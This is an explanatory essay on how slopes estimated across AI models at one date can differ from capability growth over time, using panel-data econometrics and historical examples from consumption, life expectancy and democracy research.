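# Why comparisons between AI models can mislead forecasts of AI progress over time

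## What do forecasters read from a plot of many AI models?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a chart that plots many AI models as points. A point's horizontal position shows how much computing power the developer used to train the model, and its height shows how well the model does on tests. Models trained with more computing power tend to score higher, so a straight line through the points slopes upward. A forecaster who expects developers to use ten times more computing power in a year or two can follow the line that far and read off a score. This method uses differences between models that exist at one time to predict how the best models will change over time. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how such predictions go wrong.

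### What the two axes measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the rule in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* to estimate the training compute of dozens of public models. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

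Numbers with that range do not fit on an ordinary axis, so the charts use a logarithmic scale, on which steps of equal length multiply compute by the same factor. If each step is a factor of ten, compute that grows fivefold a year covers 0.7 of a step each year and a full step in about 17 months.

The vertical axis is usually based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A well-known example is MMLU, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey of forecasting methods, reports that accuracy on MMLU rose from roughly 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. Scores then had little room to rise, so later models scored almost the same however much their abilities differed.

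Converting scores to log-odds partly corrects this flattening. The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has log-odds of 2.2 (the logarithm of 90/10), and 99% has log-odds of 4.6. On this scale, the increase from 50% to 90% is as large as the increase from 90% to nearly 99%. No transformation helps when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the test then contains no information about how far the model is above or below the test's range.

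Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes a way around that limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that took several of the tests to work out which tests are harder. The formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is short:

log-odds of expected score = benchmark slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)

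A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A benchmark's slope determines how sharply the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, they should score 25% and 72%. Epoch AI calculates the index without using compute or release date, so when the index rises with either of them, the rise comes from the test results. However, the index reduces many skills to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind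 the index, that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images.

Another measure, the 50% time horizon, uses units that a layperson can picture. It is the length of task, timed by how long skilled humans take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using a range of tasks, mostly in software. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50 minutes, as cited in AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's authors. The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Bengio and colleagues give a horizon for 2025 of about 2.5 hours at 50% success, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. METR still publishes such measurements, though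 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A scaling law describes the upward drift of the points with an empirical formula that links performance to compute, model size or data. In the classic case, a developer trains several models of different sizes in the same way and finds that the logarithm of the error falls in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises. For benchmark scores, which have a floor and a ceiling, researchers often use log-odds instead of the logarithm of the error. Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that it is an empirical observation with no mathematical guarantee, and that it may break down beyond the range developers have tried.

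### Three slopes

Statisticians distinguish between cross-sections, time series and panels. A cross-section covers many units at about the same time. One example is all the models that companies released in September 2024, whose ECI scores range from 87 for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small coding model from Alibaba, to 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini. A time series follows one quantity through time. In AI, that quantity is usually the score of the frontier, meaning the most capable models at each date. The frontier score was 137 in September 2024, 150 in August 2025, 162 in June 2026 and 174 by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set the record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. A panel combines the two by following several units or groups through several periods, such as the best model of each large developer in every year since 2023.

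Each kind of data yields its own answer to the question of how much capability comes with ten times more compute.

The *cross-model slope* is the gain in measured capability per tenfold increase in training compute, across models of about the same date. Estimating it requires a score and a compute figure for every model. Scores are easy to get, but compute figures often aren't, because developers of leading commercial models seldom publish them. The models also differ in much besides compute. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B, which different groups released three weeks apart in September 2023, have nearly the same ECI score (111.7 and 111.8). Yet Mistral 7B has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters and, on any plausible guess about its training data, took far less compute to train.

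The *same-recipe slope* is the same gain, estimated only within a family of models that differ in size but share one set of algorithms and data. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is a simple example because Meta trained every size on about 2 trillion tokens, so ten times the parameters meant ten times the compute. In the table that Epoch AI publishes with its trend analysis, the version with 7 billion parameters has an ECI of 98.4 and the version with 70 billion has 113.6, so the slope is about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. This estimate is rough because the 90% intervals around the two scores are 16 and 12 points wide. The slope also varies between families. Ruan and colleagues found nearly straight lines within each family they examined, but on their own capability scale the slope ranged from 0.06 for Meta's older OPT models to 0.25 for its CodeLlama models.

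The *over-time slope* is the growth of frontier capability divided by the growth of frontier training compute over the same years. It is calculated from two time series, without a cross-section of models. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. If compute grew fivefold a year, or 0.7 of a tenfold step, the over-time slope was about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. Before that, the frontier among models not trained for "reasoning", which means working through intermediate steps before answering, rose 6 points a year, giving a slope of about 9. Both slopes are rough because the fivefold figure describes a longer period than either trend. Still, the slope more than doubled while the assumed growth of compute stayed the same, which is a first sign that the slope includes gains that had other causes.

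### From a slope to a forecast

The most direct extrapolation is along the compute axis. A forecaster fits a line and reads off the score at ten times the compute of today's best model. If the line rises 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute and the best model scores 140, the forecast is 155. By Epoch AI's formula, the expected score would then rise from 25% to about 88% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to about 68% on WeirdML. Bengio and colleagues reason this way when they write that ten times more training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and they note that developers and investors base major decisions on this. Their statement rests on scaling laws, which come from experiments with a shared recipe. On a chart of models from many developers, however, "ten times more compute" refers to the cross-model slope.

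Ruan and colleagues tried to address that difference. They gathered 77 public models from 21 families and fitted a separate line from compute to capability for each family. They then assumed that a given level of capability leads to the same results on harder tasks, whichever family a model belongs to. This let them use models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. The method succeeded at predicting one test result from others, including GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. A forecaster who wants to know how capable models trained with next year's compute will be has no such scores to start from.

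Many forecasters extend a trend by calendar date without accounting for compute. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Ho and colleagues did the same over a longer span on an earlier version of the scale. They found frontier growth of 0.55 units a year, extended it to October 2028 and translated the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, which could bend if compute growth slowed. Forecasters also extrapolate time horizons directly. Bengio and colleagues note that the 80% horizon has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks of several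 hours by 2027 and tasks of several days by 2030. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

A third method puts compute back in and adds a second source of growth. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute that a model needs to reach a fixed level of capability, whatever its cause. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. The equation that Ho and colleagues use shows how the two combine:

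capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is the same-recipe slope and b is the quality of the recipe. The right-hand side equals k × ln(training compute × e^(b/k)), and the product inside the brackets is effective compute. The estimate of k from three Llama families is 0.168, or 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so better recipes multiplied effective compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. If actual compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and capability should rise by 0.168 × ln 30, or 0.57 units a year.

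That is very near the 0.55 units that Ho and colleagues observed, but the agreement proves little. They calculated the growth in b by subtracting the contribution of compute from the capabilities of frontier models, so the two parts must add up to roughly the total. The split between them is much less certain. Across the three families, their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain ranged from no gain to a factor of 50.

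Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, have relied heavily on this method. Sarma and colleagues describe "compute-centric" models, which compare growing compute and improving algorithms with a threshold, such as an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity. Analysts who recently put updated trends into these models got central dates around 2030, whereas they had previously got 2040. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such results because modest changes in the assumptions about biological efficiency can move the date by decades.

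The remaining extrapolation converts a gap between two models into time. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. They compared it directly with older models. Others divide the gap by the frontier's yearly growth. Ho and colleagues noted that the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, which at 0.55 units a year is a little over four months.

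The estimated lag depends heavily on the growth rate used to convert points into time. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its ECI was 157.3, about 5 points below the record at the time. That gap is a lag of four to five months at 14 points a year, but ten months at the earlier period's rate of 6 points a year. Anyone who uses such a lag to forecast when Moonshot will reach the old record also assumes that it will improve as fast as the frontier did, with whatever compute and algorithms it can get.

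A chart of today's models shows only the cross-model slope, but a forecast for the coming years needs the over-time slope, or separate estimates of what compute and better recipes will add. When can forecasters use the cross-model slope in place of the over-time slope?

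## Why can the slope across models differ from the slope over time?

Developers who release models in the same year have read the same published research and can use much the same public data and software. Comparing their models with one another therefore doesn't measure the effect of these shared resources. From one year to the next, however, shared knowledge improves while compute grows, and frontier models gain from both. A short equation shows how much the cross-model slope and the over-time slope can differ as a result.

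### A panel equation

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation of this form to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

capability = slope × log compute + period constant + developer constant + remainder

Their measure of capability is the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The logarithm of compute has base 10, so the slope is the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in training compute. All models from one period (a year, in the examples below) share a period constant, which rises when the whole field learns to get more out of the same compute. All models from one developer share a developer constant, which covers lasting differences in skill, data and engineering. Economists call such constants fixed effects. The remainder covers anything specific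 to a single model.

Suppose for now that all developers are equally good and that the remainder is zero. Two models from the same year then have the same constants, which cancel when a forecaster subtracts one capability from the other. Only the slope times the difference in log compute is left, so the cross-model slope equals the slope in the equation. Between the frontier models of two successive years, the year constant does not cancel:

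rise in capability = slope × rise in log compute + rise in the year constant

Dividing by the rise in log compute gives the over-time slope:

over-time slope = cross-model slope + (yearly rise in the year constant ÷ yearly rise in log compute)

In a toy example, the cross-model slope is 1 unit per tenfold increase in compute, and the year constant rises by 0.6 units a year. Frontier compute grows about fourfold a year, which is 0.6 of a tenfold step on a log scale. The frontier therefore gains 0.6 units a year from compute and 0.6 from the year constant. Dividing the total gain of 1.2 units by 0.6 of a step gives an over-time slope of 2 units per tenfold increase in compute, twice the cross-model slope.

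Now let the models of year 0 with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP have capabilities of 3, 4 and 5. A forecaster draws a line through them, guesses future compute correctly and reads off the capability of the frontier:

| Year | Frontier compute (FLOP) | Forecast from the year-0 line | Actual capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 | 7.4 |
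| 5 | 10²⁸ | 8.0 | 11.0 |

The forecast misses half of the gain, and adding more models from year 0 would not improve it. In each later year, the line through that year's models again has a slope of 1 but lies 0.6 units higher than the previous year's line.

These numbers are not extreme. With the estimates of Ho and colleagues and fivefold yearly growth in compute, the slope over time is 0.39 + 0.297/0.7, or about 0.81. That is also roughly twice the same-recipe slope, though the split between the two terms is uncertain.

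Economists have the same problem with production functions, the equations that link a firm's output to its inputs. In any one year, large and small firms use that year's technology, so a cross-section of firms gives information only about economies of scale, as Greene pointed out in an econometrics textbook. A time series mixes the effects of scale with those of technological change. In AI, training compute corresponds to scale and the year constant to technology.

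### When better developers buy more compute

Some developers have better methods than others. Suppose that in year 0 developer A trains with 10²³ FLOP, B with 10²⁴ and C with 10²⁵, and that their developer constants are 0, 0.5 and 1. Their models now have capabilities of 3, 4.5 and 6, so the cross-model slope is 1.5. But if A used ten times as much compute and kept its own methods, it would gain only 1 unit. The other half unit of the gap between A and B comes from B's better methods.

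This pattern is plausible because a developer that gets more capability out of each FLOP has more to gain from buying compute and probably finds investors more easily. The opposite is also possible, because a developer that is short of compute has a stronger motive to use it efficiently. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers of larger models use compute less efficiently, which would make the cross-model slope too shallow, but their estimate was too imprecise to settle the question.

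The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the error:

measured slope = true slope + effect of the omitted cause × (covariance of the omitted cause with log compute ÷ variance of log compute)

The fraction in brackets is the slope from regressing the omitted cause on log compute. In the example, the developer constant rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, and each unit of it adds one unit of capability, so the error is 0.5. There is no error if the omitted cause has no effect on capability or is unrelated to compute. Otherwise the error persists however many models the forecaster collects. *Models for Panel Data*, a chapter from a later edition of the same textbook, describes the ordinary least-squares estimate in this situation as biased and inconsistent. An inconsistent estimate would miss the true value even with unlimited data.

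Farm economists encountered this error early. A skilled farmer gets more out of each worker and therefore tends to hire more workers, but the data contain no measure of skill. Dupont-Kieffer and Pirotte (2011), in *The Early Years of Panel Data Econometrics*, describe how the economist Yair Mundlak dealt with the problem in 1961. Mundlak had data on 66 farms in Israel from 1954 to 1958 and assumed that each farm's quality of management stayed the same over those five years. Giving each farm its own constant would then remove the influence of management and anything else that did not change.

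Mundlak estimated the production function four times, with constants for years only, for farms only, for both, and for neither. He called the difference that the farm constants made to the estimates the "management bias". The farm constants were highly significant, which suggested that the usual regressions without them were biased.

A farm's management is more likely to stay constant over five years than the methods of an AI developer, which may change its whole approach between two models. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, such changes are part of the remainder. If they tend to coincide with increases in compute, the slope will still be wrong despite the developer constants.

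### Comparisons between units and within them

A researcher who includes a constant for each farm is in effect comparing each farm with itself. Economists call the result a within estimate because it uses only each unit's deviations from its own average. A between estimate uses only the averages, so it compares units with one another.

*The Validity of Cross-Sectionally Estimated Behavior Equations in Time Series Applications* (Kuh, 1959) examined why cross-sections and time series often give different answers. Kuh used data on individual firms to estimate three equations that explained a firm's investment by its internal funds and its capital stock. A firm that always has more cash than its rivals may also have a better market or better managers. Comparing a firm with itself a year earlier removes such lasting differences between firms, so the link between cash and investment need not be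 equally strong in both comparisons. Kuh saw a substantial advantage in having both kinds of data for the same firms.

A regression that ignores the groups gives a mixture of the two estimates. With a single explanatory variable, the result in *Models for Panel Data* comes down to

pooled slope = w × within slope + (1 − w) × between slope

where w is the share of the variation in the explanatory variable that lies within groups.

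Fitting one line to AI models from several years, without regard to their dates, is a pooled regression with years as the groups. Suppose that, in the toy example with equally good developers, each year brings three models: one at the frontier, one with a tenth of the frontier model's compute and one with a hundredth. The within slope is the cross-model slope of 1, and the between slope is the over-time slope of 2. The pooled slope is 1.12 with two years of data, 1.40 with four years and 1.74 with eight. It rises because more of the variation in compute lies between years as the years accumulate, which reduces w, the weight on the within slope, from 0.88 to 0.26. A forecaster who saw the line steepen as the chart was updated might conclude that compute had become more effective, although only the span of the data had changed.

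Developers can serve as the groups instead. Mundlak returned to the subject in 1978 with a way to describe unit constants that are correlated with the explanatory variable, which *Models for Panel Data* also sets out. In terms of AI developers, it reads

developer constant = γ × developer's average log compute + unrelated part

If β is the true slope, the between estimate equals β + γ. For A, B and C, β is 1 and γ is 0.5, so comparing their averages gives a slope of 1.5. Averaging over more years does not remove γ, because a developer's lasting advantage in methods remains in its average. To separate β from γ, a researcher can add each developer's average log compute to the regression. The coefficient on that average then estimates γ, and the coefficient on log compute itself estimates β.

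The within estimate removes the developer constants but not the year constant. If A, B and C all raise their compute by 0.6 of a step a year, each gains 1.2 units a year, and the within slope is 2. The same data give a slope of 1.5 between developers and 2 within them, while the true effect of compute is 1.

To recover the slope of 1, the researcher needs a constant for each developer as well as each year, and developers whose compute grows at different rates. Suppose developer A raises its compute by 0.8 of a step in a year and developer B by 0.4. Including the 0.6 units from the year constant, A gains 1.4 units and B gains 1.0. A gains 0.4 units more than B from an extra 0.4 of a step, so the slope is 1. If both had grown at the same rate, the researcher could not have made this comparison and would have needed developers that release models of several sizes in one year.

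Even a large panel can contain very little variation over time within each unit. *Models for Panel Data* gives the example of World Health Organization data on 191 countries, 140 of which have figures for five years. Over 99% of the variation in health spending and in education was between countries, so the data were only slightly more informative than a single cross-section.

### When slopes differ between units

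All the examples so far assume that every developer has the same slope. In *The Analysis of a Cross Section of Time Series*, Rosenberg (1973) considered this assumption, made in models that let only the constants vary, unreasonable in most economic applications. It also looks doubtful in AI, because the slopes of Ruan and colleagues' model families varied widely.

*Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels* (Pesaran and Smith, 1995) compares four ways to estimate an average slope when the slope differs between units: pooling all the data, adding the units up into one aggregate series, estimating each unit separately and averaging the results, and running a regression across units. If the slopes differ at random and the outcome depends only on current conditions, all four give unbiased estimates.

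But pooling and aggregating can be highly misleading when the outcome also depends on its own past, as employment does if firms cannot hire and fire immediately. A pooled regression uses one slope for all units, so part of each unit's response ends up in the error term. When the explanatory variable changes slowly, that part persists from year to year and looks like slow adjustment. Pesaran and Smith found that the regression across units can still recover the long-run effects. They illustrated their results with labour demand in 38 British industries over 30 years.

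Their result is a reason to use cross-sections. AI capabilities probably do depend on their own past, since developers reuse code, data and even the outputs of earlier models. But if developers with steeper slopes also buy more compute, the cross-section gives the wrong slope too, because the differences in slope are then another omitted cause correlated with compute.

Differences in slope may also explain why, in the ECI figures, the same-recipe slope for Llama 2 was about 15 points but the over-time slope before reasoning models was only about 9. If one slope applied to all models, the year constant would have had to fall by about 4 points a year, which would mean the field had been getting worse at training models. More likely, compute raised frontier scores by less than the Llama 2 figure suggests, or that figure is too high, which is possible given the wide intervals around the Llama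 2 scores.

### The missing intercept

Comparing A and B recovered the effect of compute only because the 0.6 units that both gained from the year constant cancelled out. Economists call the part that cancels the "missing intercept". Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025) write in *Estimating the Missing Intercept* that this problem often arises when researchers use cross-sectional data to study a whole economy, because fixed effects absorb economy-wide effects and policy responses.

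A typical case is a government that sends larger tax rebates to some households than to others. Comparing the households shows how much more those with larger rebates spend, but not how the programme changed prices, wages or interest rates, because those changes affected all households alike.

Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, uses time-series evidence to recover the lost part. Wolf gives conditions under which extra private spending sets off the same economy-wide reactions as extra government spending. Under those conditions, researchers can use existing time-series estimates of the fiscal multiplier, the change in output per dollar of government spending. If the multiplier is about one, these reactions roughly cancel out, so the missing intercept is close to zero. Wolf applies this method to the 2008 American tax rebates. Matthes and colleagues instead estimate the economy-wide and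 unit-level effects jointly from a panel.

There is no comparable reason to think that the missing intercept in AI is close to zero, because it contains all the progress in methods that developers share. Some of that progress may come from compute. If every developer buys ten times more compute, the field can run many more experiments, and the lessons spread through papers and staff who change employers. That gain goes into the year constant, so a comparison between developers leaves it out even though more compute caused it.

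A larger sample of models does not solve the problem. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (Ablay, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies how firms respond to events that affect all of them, such as a change in monetary policy. Each event happens once per period, however many firms are in the data, so adding firms cannot average it away. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues have data on 809 models but only three periods, so any extrapolation of shared progress from their estimates relies on two changes in the shared constant. They estimate that the constant rose by 0.70 from the first period to the second and then fell by 0.01.

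*Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2015) argues more broadly that when some events affect all units, cross-sectional data alone generally cannot identify the parameters of a statistical model, so researchers have to combine them with time-series data. This problem can affect the slope as well as the constant. If a new training method made compute more effective for every developer in one year, researchers could estimate the new slope from that year's models, but they could not tell from those models whether it would last.

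### When the two slopes coincide

Regressions across units sometimes recover long-run relations. *Cross-Section Estimation of Long-Run Relations Using Time-Compressed Data* (Ng and Gospodinov, 2026) gives the conditions for regressions that compare units' averages over many years. In the basic case, every unit has the same slope, the shocks that move the explanatory variable are unrelated to the errors in the outcome at any date, and those errors fluctuate around a stable level instead of drifting. The regression across units then converges on the slope that a long time series for a single unit would give.

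Convergence is faster than usual if the units drift apart over time, because the growing spread in the explanatory variable outweighs the noise. A wider spread can also reduce the omitted-variable error. Compute differed by one tenfold step between A and B and between B and C, and the constants differed by 0.5, so the error was 0.5. If the gaps in compute widened to three tenfold steps and the constants stayed the same, the error would fall to 0.17. But if the developers' methods also diverged, so that the gaps in their constants tripled too, the error would stay at 0.5.

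Ng and Gospodinov find that leaving out a separate constant for each unit slows the estimate's convergence but doesn't prevent it. In data on 44 countries, the long-run relation between consumption and income was reasonably well determined. The relation between economic growth and temperature in 48 American states was fragile, partly because temperatures in those states had barely diverged. They recommend averaging over periods of different lengths to check whether the estimate is stable.

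In AI, the condition that errors do not drift is the hardest to meet, because a rising year constant is a drift that all models share. Among models of one year, the regression's constant absorbs this drift, so the slope across them is not distorted, but the slope over time will differ from it. The two slopes are the same if the year constant stays level, developer constants are unrelated to compute, and the slope for today's models also holds for larger future ones. The lead must also not pass to a developer with a higher constant, because that would raise the frontier without any increase in compute. A forecaster who can estimate the growth of the year constant separately does not need it to stay level, but still needs the other conditions to hold.

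The slopes can also agree by accident. If the constants of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 0.5 and 1, the cross-model slope would be 2, the same as the over-time slope, because the advantage of the larger developers would happen to match what the field gains over time. Forecasts from the chart would be correct as long as frontier compute grew by 0.6 of a step a year. Suppose that growth slowed to 0.3 of a step a year, which is a doubling each year, while methods kept improving as before. The frontier would then gain 0.9 units a year, but a forecaster using the chart would expect only 0.6.

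## What happened when other fields predicted change from differences at one time?

Economists, demographers, political scientists and ecologists have all used differences between households, countries or places to predict what would happen as incomes or temperatures rose. When they compared these predictions with data over time, they found that the predicted changes were too small for household spending and life expectancy, probably too large for democracy, and in the wrong direction for the growth of pine trees. But the predictions were useful for some fish and plant communities.

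### Household spending and saving

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1936 that people spend only part of any increase in income, and that they usually save a larger share as their income rises. Household surveys supported this, because in each survey the families with higher incomes saved a larger share. Anyone who used this pattern as a forecast would have expected the country to save a larger share of its income as it grew richer.

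Kuznets (1946), in *Long-Term Changes, 1869-1938*, estimated American national income decade by decade. Income per head, in 1929 prices, nearly tripled, from about $214 in 1869–78 to $612 in 1919–28. Consumer goods and services made up 87.9% of national income in the first decade and 89.1% in the last, and never less than 85.9% in between. The country saved the rest by adding to its buildings, equipment, inventories and foreign claims, and this share fell from 12.1% to 10.9%. The saved share dropped to 2% in 1929–38, but Kuznets set the Depression years aside when judging the long-term trend.

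Friedman (1957), in *Introduction to "A Theory of the Consumption Function"*, called this a serious conflict of evidence. The same conflict appears in the surveys alone. Friedman's *Consistency of the Permanent Income Hypothesis with Existing Evidence* (1957), a later chapter of the same book, compares eight surveys of American families from 1888 to 1950. Average income nearly doubled after inflation, yet families spent between 89% and 92% of their income in every survey except that of 1944, when wartime saving was unusually high. Within each of the other seven surveys, families with an extra dollar of income spent, on average, only 67 to 79 cents more.

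Friedman used the line from the 1888–90 survey to predict spending in later years. It predicted that a family with the average income of 1950 would spend 77% of it and save 23%. According to the line from the 1950 survey, such a family spent 94% and saved 6%. The 1950 line also predicts poorly for earlier years. It implies that a family with the average income of 1901 spent 109% of it, which families cannot keep up for long.

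The explanation in Friedman's *The Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1957) is that one year's income is a poor guide to a family's usual means. Part of it, the permanent component, reflects lasting things such as wealth, training and occupation. The rest is transitory and comes from events such as an illness, a lucky sale or an unusually good harvest, or from errors in the survey. If families spend a fixed fraction k of permanent income and do not adjust their spending to transitory income, then

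slope across families = k × (variance of permanent income ÷ variance of measured income)

Suppose families spend 90% of their permanent income, which is 80, 100 or 120 with equal probability. Whatever its permanent income, each family is equally likely to have a bad year (20 less), a normal year or a good year (20 more). Among nine families, one for each combination, a survey would find the following:

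| Income this year | Number of families | Average permanent income | Average spending | Share of income spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 80 | 72 | 120% |
| 80 | 2 | 90 | 81 | 101% |
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 120 | 2 | 110 | 99 | 83% |
| 140 | 1 | 120 | 108 | 77% |

Spending rises by 9 for every 20 of income, a slope of 0.45. This is half of 0.9 because half of the variance in income is transitory. The families with an income of 140 seem thrifty only because they are having a good year.

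If every income doubles, including the good-year and bad-year swings, average income becomes 200 and average spending 180, still 90%. A forecaster using the old survey line would expect spending of only 135, or 67.5% of income, although no family has changed its habits. The survey line moves up whenever average income rises, much as a rising year constant moves the line up in the panel equation. The effect was milder in real American surveys. Friedman took a slope of about 0.75 as typical for non-farm families. With about 90% of income spent, this implies that about 83% of the variance in income was permanent.

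The hypothesis also predicts a flatter line where luck affects income more, as it does on farms. In 1935–36, 1% higher income went with 0.82% higher spending among nonfarm families, but only 0.65% among farm families. The figure for urban families in 1944 was 0.70%, which Friedman attributed to wartime upheaval in jobs and incomes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the surveys also had different rules about which families could take part, and those rules affected the slope.

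One objection to Friedman's hypothesis is that people spend windfalls. Friedman replied that they often spend them on durable goods, which count partly as saving if consumption means using goods rather than buying them. But the surveys counted purchases of durable goods other than houses as consumption, so he could not test the hypothesis with the definition of consumption it required.

Dorothy Brady and Rose Friedman, and later James Duesenberry, offered a rival explanation, that a family's spending depends on its income relative to that of its neighbours. This leads to the same forecast, since a general rise in income leaves relative positions unchanged. A forecaster could see the danger without choosing between the explanations, because two surveys from different decades were enough to show that the line relating spending to income had moved.

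Forecasts based on data over time could also fail. Economists had estimated the relation between income and saving from the years between the world wars, but Friedman reports that Americans saved much less after the Second World War than that relation implied. The interwar series was short and included large booms and slumps, so it probably also mixed temporary changes in income with lasting ones.

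### Life expectancy and national income

In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per head for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, people in richer countries lived longer, but the curve was steep among poor countries and almost flat among rich ones.

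As countries became richer, they moved along the curve relating income to life expectancy, but the whole curve also rose. *Mortality and development revisited* (1985) reports that, at the same real income per head, a country's life expectancy was on average 9.7 years higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. A demographer in the 1930s who knew every country's income in the 1960s, and used the 1930s curve to predict life expectancy, would have been almost ten years too low on average.

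Preston estimated that income growth accounted for only 10 to 25% of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Preston attributed the rest mainly to the spread of medical and public-health methods, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides against malaria, which could reach a poor country before it became rich. The countries compared in the 1930s data differed in how much medicine they could afford, but none had the medicine available in the 1960s.

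This estimate measures the gain in life expectancy that income does not explain, which is only an indirect measure of medicine's effect. Literacy and nutrition had also improved in many countries by more than their incomes would suggest, so the 1985 paper examined how much these two contributed to the shift. Other demographers have since plotted life expectancy against years of schooling instead of income and found a relation that moved much less over time. If they are right, some of the gain Preston attributed to medical progress came from education. Under either explanation, a forecast made from income alone would have been wrong.

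Later evidence supports the shift more strongly than its explanation. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022), which covers the past 150 years, confirms that the relation between life expectancy and income moved outward. It finds that economic growth and public provision of health care contributed to longer lives, but that advances in medical knowledge were also important. Life expectancy kept rising from 1920 to 1970, even though average incomes stagnated or fell across countries for much of 1914–1950.

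A forecaster could have noticed the problem from those years, because life expectancy should have stalled along with income if countries had simply moved along a fixed curve. Comparing the curves for the 1900s and 1930s would also have revealed a shift, even to someone who didn't know its cause. Short periods are less informative because income takes time to affect health, and the effects of small changes in income are hard to separate from other influences.

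The split between income and everything else also depends on whose income one counts. A poor country could benefit from a vaccine without any growth of its own, but growth in richer countries may have helped pay for the research. Preston's 10 to 25% covers only the effect of a country's own income, so it would underestimate what the world would have lost if incomes had stopped growing everywhere.

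### Income and democracy

Richer countries are more often democracies, and many political scientists since the 1950s have argued that countries become democratic as they grow richer. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared tested this in *Income and Democracy* (2008). Using data at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, they measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated an equation of this form:

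democracy = a × democracy five years earlier + b × log income five years earlier + year constant

Here b was 0.072 and a was 0.71. The predicted effect of doubling a country's income was a 0.05 rise in its score after five years. Because part of each gain carries over into the next period, the rise would eventually reach 0.17. Adding a constant for each country made the estimate depend on whether a country became more democratic after its own income rose. With these constants, b fell to 0.010, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the eventual effect of doubling income fell to about 0.01.

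A simpler check gave the same result. Between 1970 and 1995, countries with faster economic growth did not move further toward democracy than countries with slower growth. A forecaster who had plotted changes in democracy against changes in income, instead of plotting their levels, would have had reason to doubt predictions based on the cross-country line.

Acemoglu and colleagues attributed the cross-country pattern to critical moments in history, such as colonisation or independence, when some societies developed institutions that favoured both prosperity and democracy and others developed institutions that favoured neither. Over 500 years, income and democracy did change together, which accounts for the strong correlation among countries today. On this account, the path a society had taken caused both changes, so we should not expect a country that grew richer for another reason to become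 more democratic.

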